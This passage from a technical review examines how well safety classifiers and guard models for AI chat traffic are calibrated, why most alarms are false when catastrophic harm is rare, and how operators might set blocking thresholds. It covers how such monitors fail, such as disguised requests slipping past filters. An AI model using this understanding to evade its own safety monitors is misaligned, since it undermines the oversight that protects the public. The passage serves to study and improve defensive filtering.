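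Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, got far better results from temperature scaling on six general-purpose language models. Safety-Flag combines about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. Hu fitted each model's temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and for Mistral-7B it dropped from 19.8% to 3.5%. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models were very overconfident before scaling.

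The two studies tested different models, but the source of the labelled examples probably explains much of the gap. Hu took them from the same benchmarks as the test items, while Liu and colleagues took them from a different benchmark. For catastrophic harm, a company's situation is closer to that of Liu and colleagues, because its examples come mostly from synthetic data and paid testers rather than live traffic.

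Liu and colleagues also tried two corrections that need no labels. One is contextual calibration, which runs the model on a blank input, treats the result as bias, and divides that bias out of every later score. This lowered average ECE on requests for five of the six models, by up to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank request a 99.5% probability of being safe. A blank request is safe, but the correction treats that probability as bias and multiplies WildGuard's odds of "unsafe" by about 200. Its ECE fell to 0.2% or less on two benchmarks that contain only harmful requests, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's benchmark, where most requests are safe.

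Batch calibration instead estimates the bias as the average score over a batch of inputs. It raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6% on HarmBench's plain requests, because these are all harmful and the method treated their high average score as a bias towards "unsafe". On live traffic, where nearly all exchanges are harmless, it would probably push harmless ones towards "unsafe".

### Guard models against general models

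Hu also compared the six general models with four guard models, leaving out one benchmark about everyday moral judgements.

| | False positive rate | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

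All four guard models are better calibrated than the average general model and raise fewer false alarms, but two of them miss a third to a half of the harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so its developers didn't intend it to catch many of the items it misses, but an operator relying on it would still let those items through. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlaps with some of the test items.

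The average also understates how well the best general models do. It includes Llama 3.1 8B, which flags 85% of harmless content. On the same six benchmarks, Hu's figures for the largest general model, Qwen2.5-32B, average to an ECE of 13.8%, which is lower than two of the guard models' averages. It misses 8.7% of harmful items, fewer than any guard model, though it flags 20% of harmless ones. All six general models date from 2023 or 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would work as a classifier.

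A filter can have a low ECE and still miss most harmful items. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of them, although its ECE of 12.7% was one of the two lowest among the general models.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tried a different design. Instead of predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe", their LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score is the difference:

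$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

Averaged over seven benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard had an expected calibration error of 8.75%, the lowest of 13 models, compared with 9.51% for Llama Guard 3, 10.91% for WildGuard and 13.84% for the largest Qwen3Guard model. It also had the best Brier score and made few mistakes with more than 90% confidence. It was less prone to judging the request instead of the response. When the researchers replaced safe requests with unsafe ones but kept the same safe responses, the share of responses flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and 42 for Qwen3Guard.

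The model did not lead on PHTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. Its ECE there was 15.1%, and five of the other twelve models had lower errors. The model also turns its score into a probability by assuming that half of all text is unsafe.

LLaDA-Guard and Llama Guard 3 differ by less than one percentage point, but results for the same model differ much more between studies. On OpenAI's benchmark, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3 and 33.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues measured 7.1% and 20.6%. Different instructions or binning may explain this. A published ECE is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in another system.

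### Scores stuck at zero and one

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This can improve accuracy, but it tends to push scores to the extremes.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a reasoning model with ResponseGuard, which reads a request, a response and any image and outputs a probability without generating text. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, against about 10 seconds for the reasoning model, and was slightly better at detecting harmful responses. Its expected calibration error was 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. It was still wrong in 17.2% of cases, so the low calibration error shows only that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

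The reasoning model's scores were at zero or one 99.8% of the time. When Na limited it to flagging at most 1% of harmless items, it kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity. Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's sensitivity at that limit, so the size of ResponseGuard's advantage there is unknown.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran the same safety classifier with and without reasoning. At a false positive rate of 1%, its average sensitivity was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At the default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. The researchers also stopped the reasoning after each word to see how the score changed. In one example, the classifier's estimate that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% by the end, so no threshold could separate this mistake from a correct alarm.

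Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 harmless exchanges, giving 980 of them exactly 0 and the other 20 exactly 1. The operator can accept ten false alarms, but any threshold between 0 and 1 produces 20, and the only way to get fewer is to flag nothing. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't help, because each gives equal scores the same corrected value. Storing more decimal places would break some of the ties, but that helps only if the false alarms have slightly lower scores than the harmful exchanges.

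Asking a model to state its confidence as a number causes a similar problem. Models state only a few distinct numbers, so many items get the same score. Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities behind the model's answer for all six general models, but worse at ranking errors. Chegini and colleagues found that, for QwQ-32B without reasoning at a 1% false positive rate, average sensitivity was 30.6% with those probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. Stated confidence detected nothing on five of the nine datasets.

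Averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning may recover some of the loss. Chegini and colleagues showed this for a different task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. On questions about COVID-19, sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped there because the model made few false alarms to begin with. Averaging still requires the slow reasoning step, so it is hard to use on a response as it is being written.

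### When the definition of harm changes

A classifier can also fail because its operator changes the policy. Ding and colleagues built the FlexBench benchmark to test this. It contains 2,000 requests and 2,000 exchanges at five levels of severity, from benign to extreme, and is scored under three policies. The strict policy treats everything above benign as harmful, the moderate policy also allows low severity, and the loose policy treats only high and extreme severity as harmful. For models that label text safe or unsafe, the researchers chose a new threshold for each policy on a separate validation set.

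Even so, Qwen3Guard's F1 on requests fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, and BingoGuard's fell from 81.8 to 68.3. The researchers' own FlexGuard fell less, from 84.0 to 78.3.

Part of this drop occurs because F1 falls as harmful items become rarer, and half of the items are harmful under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% under both policies would score 84 under the strict one and 76 under the loose one. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3Guard scored lowest on exchanges under the strict policy, at 69.2, and highest under the moderate one, at 81.2.

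Some of the results also come from thresholds that no company could use, because they apparently made the models flag every item. These thresholds were chosen to maximise F1 on the validation set. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.67 if half of the items are harmful, and 54.55 if 37.5% are. WildGuard got exactly these scores on exchanges under the strict and moderate policies, respectively. Llama Guard 3 also scored 66.67 under the strict policy, on both requests and exchanges.

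### How far the results carry over to catastrophic harm

The benchmarks contain far more harm than live traffic. Half of Safety-Flag is harmful by design, and the harmful share of the main datasets Liu and colleagues used ranges from 13% to 100%. Scores calibrated on these benchmarks will be much too high for live traffic, as will scores learned from synthetic data.

The labels are a bigger obstacle, because almost all of them are only safe or unsafe. An insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent get the same label, and insults are far more common, so a low expected calibration error (ECE) is little evidence that the scores for weapons are right. FlexBench has severity levels, but even its loose policy combines high and extreme, so it never tests the threshold between them, which a filter for catastrophic harm would need.

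The strictest false positive rate in these tests, 1%, is also about 20 times the rate at which Anthropic's system flagged live traffic in its trial, which was roughly 0.05%. Small benchmarks can't measure a false positive rate that low. ToxicChat has the most safe items of any dataset in the study by Liu and colleagues, 2,491, and at a rate of 0.05% a classifier would wrongly flag about one of them.

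Hu reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items, which shows differences that a single figure would miss. Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE of 36.8% overall, but 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on harmless ones. However, these separate figures don't measure calibration alone. The earlier classifier, which gives every exchange a score of 0.2 when two in ten are harmful, is perfectly calibrated. Yet it is 80% confident in "safe" for every harmful exchange and wrong each time, so its ECE on harmful items is 80%. For the top grade, the relevant comparison is between the predicted probability of that grade and how often experts confirm it, which none of these studies reports.

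Filters also have to classify text other than chat. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on formats such as operator-written policies and logs of an AI agent's actions. Every public guard model they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one unfamiliar format. They then took 1,000 safety cases, presented each in several forms, including a request, a conversation and an agent log, and trained a small model to judge all versions of a case alike. This training lowered the model's ECE on unfamiliar formats by an average of 35 percentage points.

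Their training penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence because a human can review an uncertain case. But it penalises an overconfident "unsafe" as much as an overconfident "safe", even though letting through instructions for a weapon could do much more harm than blocking a legitimate user.

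## Why are most alarms false when the harm is rare?

Most alarms are false because harmless exchanges vastly outnumber catastrophic ones. Even a tiny error rate on the harmless exchanges can produce far more false alarms than there are catastrophic exchanges. The share of alarms that are correct therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier.

### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule gives the precision from three numbers: the base rate *π*, the sensitivity *s* and the false positive rate *q*. Of *N* exchanges, *πN* are harmful, and the classifier flags *sπN* of them. The other (1 − *π*)*N* are harmless, and it flags *q*(1 − *π*)*N* of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

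$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

*PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of phishing websites, uses the same formula to show why precision falls with the base rate.

Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges, of which one in a million is catastrophic. Its classifier flags 95% of the catastrophic exchanges and 0.05% of the others.

| | Catastrophic | Legitimate | Total |
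|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 50,000 | 50,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 99,949,900 | 99,949,905 |
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 | 100,000,000 |

The precision is 95 out of 50,095, so about one flag in 530 is correct. Perfect sensitivity would improve this only to about one in 500, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would improve it to one in 54. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concludes that the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins to computer systems. For half of the flags to be correct, the company's classifier could wrongly flag only 95 of its nearly 100 million legitimate exchanges, a false positive rate of about one in a million.

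Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, expresses the requirement as a likelihood ratio, *s*/*q*, which is how many times more likely a tool is to flag a true case than a false one. For at least half of a tool's flags to be correct, this ratio must be at least (1 − *π*)/*π*, where *π* is the base rate. The minimum is 9 at a base rate of 10%, 99 at 1% and 999,999 at one in a million.

Pollanen studied the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. If 3% of defendants are arrested for one, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half its flags to be right. The published evidence suggests current tools reach 2 to 6, and even at 6, only about 16% of their flags would be right. The company's classifier has a ratio of 1,900, but its flags are right far less often because catastrophic exchanges are much rarer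 than violent arrests.

The next table gives the precision of three classifiers, all with a sensitivity of 95%.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | 0.05% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.95% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 95% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 16% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.2% | 49% |

All three look nearly perfect on a benchmark where half the items are harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes that tests of defences against faked video and voice calls report precision at a stated base rate for the intended use. Nobody knows the base rate of catastrophic exchanges well, so a company would have to report precision at several plausible rates.

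When harm is rare, the flag rate limits a filter's precision, because correct flags can't outnumber harmful exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system on live traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If one in a million exchanges was catastrophic, at most one flag in 500 could have caught a catastrophic one, however good the classifier.

### Correcting a score learned on balanced data

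Engineers often train classifiers on data that is about half harmful. A score of 0.9 from such a classifier means a 90% chance of harm when half of all exchanges are harmful. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe the same problem in medical studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people (*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*).

Balanced data is still a sensible choice for training. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss a dataset of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries. The countries were at war in only 1,042 of them. Researchers could leave out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful observations with little effect on their conclusions, provided they correct the probabilities afterwards.

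The correction adds a constant to the log-odds of every score:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{live}}}{1-\pi_{\text{live}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

Here *p* is the original score, *p′* is the corrected score, and the two *π*s are the base rates in live traffic and in the training data. Elkan (2001) proves an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and King and Zeng apply the same shift to the constant term of a logistic regression.

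A classifier trained on data that is 50% harmful gives an output a score of 0.9. The log-odds of that score are ln 9, or 2.20. The training base rate adds no correction, because its odds are 1 and ln 1 is 0. At a live base rate of one in a million, the log-odds of harm are −13.82. Adding 2.20 gives −11.62, which converts to a probability of 0.000009, or about 9 in a million.

A score of 0.5 becomes a corrected risk of one in a million, so an exchange with that score is no riskier than the average one. A score of 0.999 becomes about one in 1,000. An exchange is more likely than not to be catastrophic only if its original score is above 0.999999. Rounding can therefore destroy most of the useful information. A system that stores scores to three decimal places would record 1.000 both for an exchange scored above 0.999999 and for one scored 0.9996, whose corrected risk is about one in 400.

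The correction assumes that the scores were calibrated for the training data. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives a score of 0.99 when the correct score is 0.90. The corrected risk is then 99 in a million instead of 9, which is 11 times the correct value. An engineer should fix the overconfidence first, for example by temperature scaling, and then shift the base rate.

The correction lets the operator see how small the risk behind each flag is, but it doesn't make the alarms more accurate. It keeps the scores in the same order, so, as Pollanen proves, it can't raise precision at the matching threshold. The filter flags the same 50,095 exchanges, and the same 95 of them are catastrophic.

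King and Zeng also warn of an error in the opposite direction. Logistic regression fitted to data with very few events tends to underestimate their probability, even with thousands of observations. The few harmful examples rarely include the least obvious ones, so the model places the boundary of harm too far out. In a simplified case with one variable, they estimate the bias in the log-odds at about −0.5 divided by the number of events. With ten harmful examples, the estimated odds would be about 5% too low, which is tiny compared with a correction by a factor of a million. The bias could be larger in a model with many variables, and their formulas don't cover large neural networks.

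### When the base rate is unknown

Saerens and colleagues estimate an unknown base rate from unlabelled data. Their method starts from the training base rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it with a neural network trained on balanced artificial data. When 10% of the test cases were positive, the method estimated 14.7% on average, and correcting the scores with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting them with the true base rate gave 94.0%.

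An error of a few percentage points does little damage at 10% but would make the estimate worthless at one in a million. An older method, which Saerens and colleagues used for comparison, works backwards from the flag rate *f*:

$$\pi = \frac{f - q}{s - q}$$

In the company's case, *f* is 0.0501%. If the company believes that its false positive rate is 0.049% when it is really 0.050%, the formula gives a base rate of about 12 in a million instead of one in a million. To get a usable answer, the company would need to know its false positive rate to within a small fraction of one in a million, or have experts label samples of its traffic.

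### When harmful and harmless exchanges change

Elkan, like Saerens and colleagues, assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless exchanges change between training and use. The exchanges in each class must look as they did in training, but live traffic can break this assumption for either class.

Attackers change what harmful exchanges look like. Suppose a new disguise cuts the filter's sensitivity from 95% to 50%. The filter now misses 50 catastrophic exchanges instead of 5, although the base rate is the same. These misses stay hidden even after the correction, because the disguised exchanges still have low scores.

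The false positive rate can change when users bring up new topics. During a disease outbreak, for example, many more people would ask legitimate questions about viruses. If this raised the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.2%, the company would have 200,000 false alarms, and about one flag in 2,100 would be correct. Even without an outbreak, one set of ordinary chats can differ a good deal from another. The classifier that Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations refused only 0.038% of Anthropic's live traffic.

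The harmful and harmless examples in the training data may differ in more than harm. King and Zeng give the example of a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy people from the whole US population. The two groups differ in their readiness to see a doctor as well as in their health, so a model could mistake one difference for the other. Similarly, a classifier trained on machine-written weapons requests and ordinary chats may learn to recognise technical language, and then flag working biologists. King and Zeng suggest drawing the healthy group from people who took the same cancer test and did not have the disease. For a filter, the equivalent would be legitimate questions from scientists and security testers.

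### Why ROC curves hide the problem

Researchers often summarise a classifier with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve measures how well the classifier ranks harmful outputs above harmless ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Neither axis depends on the base rate, so the curve looks the same whether harm is common or rare.

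Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, then on 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative ones. At one threshold, it found 500 of the positives both times, but its false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, while the ROC curve didn't change.

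Because catastrophic harm is so rare, the part of the ROC curve that matters is too small to see. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, a false positive rate of 0.05% lies a twentieth of a millimetre from the left edge. Within that gap, the share of flags that are correct ranges from one in 530 to one in two. The area under the curve can also mislead. Suppose every catastrophic exchange ranks just below the top 0.1% of legitimate ones. The area is 0.999, but a filter that can flag only 0.05% of traffic would catch none of them.

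A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (recall) instead. For a classifier that guesses at random, the curve is a flat line at the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier retested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. On realistic data from a worm, where 111 of 13,555 candidates were real, the program with the largest area under the ROC curve scored 0.886 on that measure, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.054. That is well above the 0.008 expected from guessing, but most of its alarms would be false at almost any useful threshold. A precision-recall curve shows this problem only if the test data has a realistic base rate.

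*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not, in general, a better way to compare models than the area under the ROC curve when positive cases are rare. The paper found 424 publications that claim it is. Correcting the order of two misranked neighbouring items raises the ROC area by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more when their scores are among the highest. Where misses are especially harmful, as in cancer screening, the paper recommends the ROC area, because the cases most at risk of being missed have low scores.

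They also prove that the precision-recall area can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. An engineer who used this metric to choose a filter for several kinds of harm could pick one that is better at spotting insults but no better at spotting weapons.

McDermott and colleagues' advice on costly misses only partly applies to catastrophic harm. A hospital can set a low threshold and call back many healthy people, but a filter that blocked 10% of all chats would be unusable. Better ranking among low-scoring exchanges doesn't help if the company can never use a threshold that low. The sensitivity at the highest false positive rate the company will accept, along with the precision at several base rates, is more useful than the area under either curve. McDermott and colleagues also distinguish the areas, which are for comparing models, from the full curves, which can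 inform decisions about deployment.

### What a mostly wrong alarm is good for

A filter with a precision of one in 530 can still be useful, because the exchanges it flags are about 1,900 times as likely to be catastrophic as the average one. It narrows 100 million exchanges down to about 50,000 that contain 95% of the catastrophic ones. Among the exchanges it lets through, the risk is one in 20 million. Doctors who try to predict suicide also have to decide what to do with a high-risk group in which most people will never die by suicide.

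In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte argue for a stricter test, in which a useful classifier must clearly outperform a trivial rule, such as always choosing the more common class. A rule that calls every exchange harmless makes only 100 mistakes in 100 million, while the company's filter makes 50,005. But counting mistakes this way gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed catastrophe. If blocking an exchange prevents the harm, the filter does better than the trivial rule whenever a missed catastrophe is more than about 526 times as bad as a false alarm.

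How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. If one exchange in a million is catastrophic, at most one in 55,000 of the exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues' probe escalated would be catastrophic. This high rate of false alarms is acceptable because the user can keep chatting while the second classifier reads the exchange.

Further checks can also raise precision. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of the company's 95 correct flags and 1% of its 50,000 false ones. About 86 catastrophic and 500 legitimate exchanges remain, so about one in seven is catastrophic. But the legitimate exchanges that reach the second check are the ones the first scored as most dangerous, and a similar classifier would probably repeat many of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less in their scores on attempted attacks than two separate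 classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm about a computer break-in is costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. Ho and colleagues similarly point out that an extra identity check during a call may be acceptable in one setting and too disruptive in another.

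Pollanen worries that courts may use a "high-risk" label to keep someone in jail, which is hard to justify if the label is usually wrong. The same objection applies to punishing users because of a single flag. If each of the company's flags came from a different person, closing every flagged account would shut out about 526 legitimate users for each one who had sought help with causing catastrophic harm.

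## Where should the blocking threshold be set?

In principle, a filter should block an exchange when the expected loss from allowing it exceeds the expected loss from blocking it. For catastrophic harm, nobody knows the loss or the probability well enough to rely on this rule alone. Companies often cap the share of harmless traffic they will block and catch as much harm as they can within that cap, but any cap implies a judgment about how many harmless exchanges are worth blocking to prevent one missed case.

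### The expected-cost rule

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that an exchange is harmful, *c* the cost of blocking a legitimate user, and *L* the loss that a block averts when the exchange is harmful. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because it does damage only if the exchange is harmless. Allowing has an expected cost of *pL*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

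$$p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same threshold for doctors, who weigh the gain from treating a sick patient against the harm of treating a healthy one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is a 10% risk of dangerous cancer, which treats a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If a missed catastrophe is a million times as bad as a wrongful block, the blocking threshold is about a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe.

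Only the ratio of *L* to *c* matters, so an operator can set *c* to 1 and measure every loss in wrongful blocks. With several grades of harm, the operator multiplies the probability of each grade by its loss and adds the results. The filter should block when

$$\sum_{k} p_k L_k > p_0\,c$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the exchange is harmless, *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability that its harm is grade *k*, and *L*<sub>k</sub> is the loss that blocking prevents at that grade. Suppose the loss is 2 for a minor harm and 1,000,000 for a catastrophe.

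| | Chance of minor harm | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss if allowed | Expected cost if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange | 30% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Second exchange | 0 | 0.001% | 10 | 1.0 |

The rule allows the first exchange and blocks the second, although the first is 30,000 times as likely to be harmful. A filter that uses only the probability of "unsafe" can't do this, because any threshold low enough to block the second exchange also blocks the first. A single severity score has a similar weakness. Ding and colleagues suggest default thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for FlexGuard. These follow the bands that define the grades in its rubric and don't account for how bad a mistake at each grade would be.

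### Why the rule is fragile for catastrophes

The decision on the second exchange depends on a loss that nobody can measure. If a catastrophe were as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks instead of 1,000,000, the expected loss would be 0.1 and the rule would allow the exchange. At 100 million, the expected loss would be 1,000. The loss also depends on the model. Anthropic, for example, chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because it was better at hacking.

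In *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for rare classes, Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) say that putting numbers on these costs can be "difficult or immoral". As a workaround, they mention setting the cost of a missed rare case to the ratio of common cases to rare ones. At a base rate of one in a million, this treats a missed catastrophe as equal to 999,999 wrongful blocks. But if catastrophes became ten times rarer, that number would rise tenfold, even though each catastrophe would be as bad as before.

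The probability is just as hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that a group of exchanges has a risk below one in a million, experts would have to label about 3 million of them and find none harmful. Without such a check, an ordinary calibration error can reverse the decision. The overconfident classifier in the previous section overstated the corrected risk by a factor of 11. If the second exchange's probability of 0.001% were too high by the same factor, its true expected loss would be 0.9, and the rule would allow the exchange.

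A block also prevents only part of the harm, since a determined user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Vickers and colleagues show how this raises the threshold in medicine. Suppose a drug causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients, and the side effect is as bad as the heart attack the drug is meant to prevent. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking only when that risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold is 5%. Similarly, if a block prevents 1% of a loss of 1,000,000, then *L* is 10,000 and the threshold rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

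How much harm one block averts may depend on which other answers are blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper on Anthropic's first system of this kind, describes an attacker who needs help with a long series of steps and has a 60% chance of a detailed answer and a 40% chance of a partial one at each step. If partial answers were useless, the attacker would complete a ten-step project about 0.6% of the time, so blocking some of the answers would avert most of the harm. The researchers call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker who could retry each failed step would do much better.

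### Would a large enough loss block everything?

One objection to the rule is that a large enough *L* justifies blocking all traffic. In the previous section's example, the exchanges the filter lets through still have an average risk of one in 20 million. If a catastrophe is 100 million times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is one in 100 million, and blocking them all would do less expected harm than allowing them.

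The usual reply is that the filter can respond in other ways besides refusing, and responses that harm legitimate users less have a lower *c*. Suppose a refusal harms a legitimate user by 1 unit and averts 90% of a loss of 1,000,000 units, while falling back to a less capable model harms the user by 0.1 units and averts 80%. If refusal were the only option, the filter should refuse above a risk of about 1.1 in a million. With both options, it should use the fallback above about 0.125 in a million and refuse only above 9 in a million, because refusal averts a further 100,000 units of loss but harms the user by a further 0.9. Users whose exchanges fall between 1.1 and 9 in a million then get a weaker answer instead of none.

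This reply only partly solves the problem of a very large *L*. If the loss were 100 million, the fallback threshold would be one in 800 million, and the less capable model would answer nearly everyone. A stronger reply is that *c* and *L* change as blocks multiply. A service that blocks everyone is useless to its legitimate users, and malicious users would move to another model, so the blocks would prevent less harm.

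### Fixing the share of false alarms

An operator can avoid naming a loss by choosing a false positive budget *α* and then finding the threshold *t* that catches the most harm within it:

$$\max_t\; s(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(t) \le \alpha$$

Here *s* is the sensitivity and *q* is the false positive rate. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. Feng and colleagues describe the reverse, capping missed rare cases and then minimizing false alarms, which is closer to how trauma services set targets for under-triage. A cap on false alarms is easier for an AI company to check because it needs only harmless examples.

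*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the minimum number of examples for a cap of *α* that holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

$$n_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)} \right\rceil$$

An engineer needs a sample of at least 2,995 harmless exchanges to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no more than 0.1%. With the minimum sample, the threshold has to be the highest score in it. The true false positive rate at that threshold would exceed 0.1% only if all 2,995 exchanges scored below the true cut-off for the top 0.1% of harmless exchanges, which has a probability of 0.999<sup>2,995</sup>, or 5%. A larger sample lets the engineer set a lower threshold, with a false positive rate closer to 0.1%. Feng and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold that flags exactly 0.1% of the sample,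 because the true rate will often be higher.

A cap of one in a million would need about 3 million harmless exchanges, which a large company can collect. The guarantee also assumes that live traffic resembles the sample. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat but 0.038% of live traffic, so the mismatch happened to result in fewer refusals.

### The price hidden in a budget

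A fixed false-positive budget implies how many wrongful blocks an operator will accept to catch one more catastrophic exchange, whether or not the operator has thought about it. The company in the earlier example has 100 million exchanges, 100 of them catastrophic, and a filter with a sensitivity of 95% at a false positive rate of 0.05%. If raising the budget from 0.04% to 0.05% had increased sensitivity from 94% to 95%, that step would have added 10,000 false alarms and caught one more catastrophic exchange. If a further step to 0.06% would increase sensitivity only to 95.5%, it would add another 10,000 false alarms and catch half an exchange more on average, or 20,000 false alarms per catch. A company that takes the first step and declines the second is acting as if one averted catastrophe were worth between 10,000 and 20,000 wrongful blocks.

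Rousson and Zumbrunn give the general formula. At the best threshold, the slope of the ROC curve, which is the gain in sensitivity per unit of extra false positive rate, satisfies

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c}{L}$$

The implied ratio *L*/*c* is therefore (1 − *π*)/*π* divided by the slope, where *π* is the base rate. If the base rate falls tenfold and a company keeps its budget fixed, it accepts ten times as many wrongful blocks for each catch. If the company believes preventing a catastrophe is worth a million wrongful blocks, a budget of 0.05% is too small.

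Google DeepMind has published figures from which a reader can work out how it traded off false alarms against missed attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose its threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The average gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

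These weights make the false-alarm rate count ten times as much as the missed-attack rate. Because harmless requests far outnumber attacks, one missed attack still counts as much as about 100,000 false alarms if one request in a million is an attack, or about 1,000 if one in 10,000 is.

The weight of 2 is likewise low because security questions are a small share of traffic, so a given error rate on them affects fewer people. It doesn't mean that wrongly blocking a security professional matters 25 times less than wrongly blocking anyone else. The weight didn't affect the threshold, because the data used to choose the threshold contained no hard negatives. On the test data, the probe the researchers selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of short hard negatives, and missed 8.6% of plain attacks.

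### Net benefit

When nobody can agree on a price, an operator can check whether a filter is worth using across a range of prices. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed this method for medicine. It subtracts false alarms from correct alarms at an exchange rate set by the threshold:

$$\text{net benefit} = s\pi - q(1-\pi)\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

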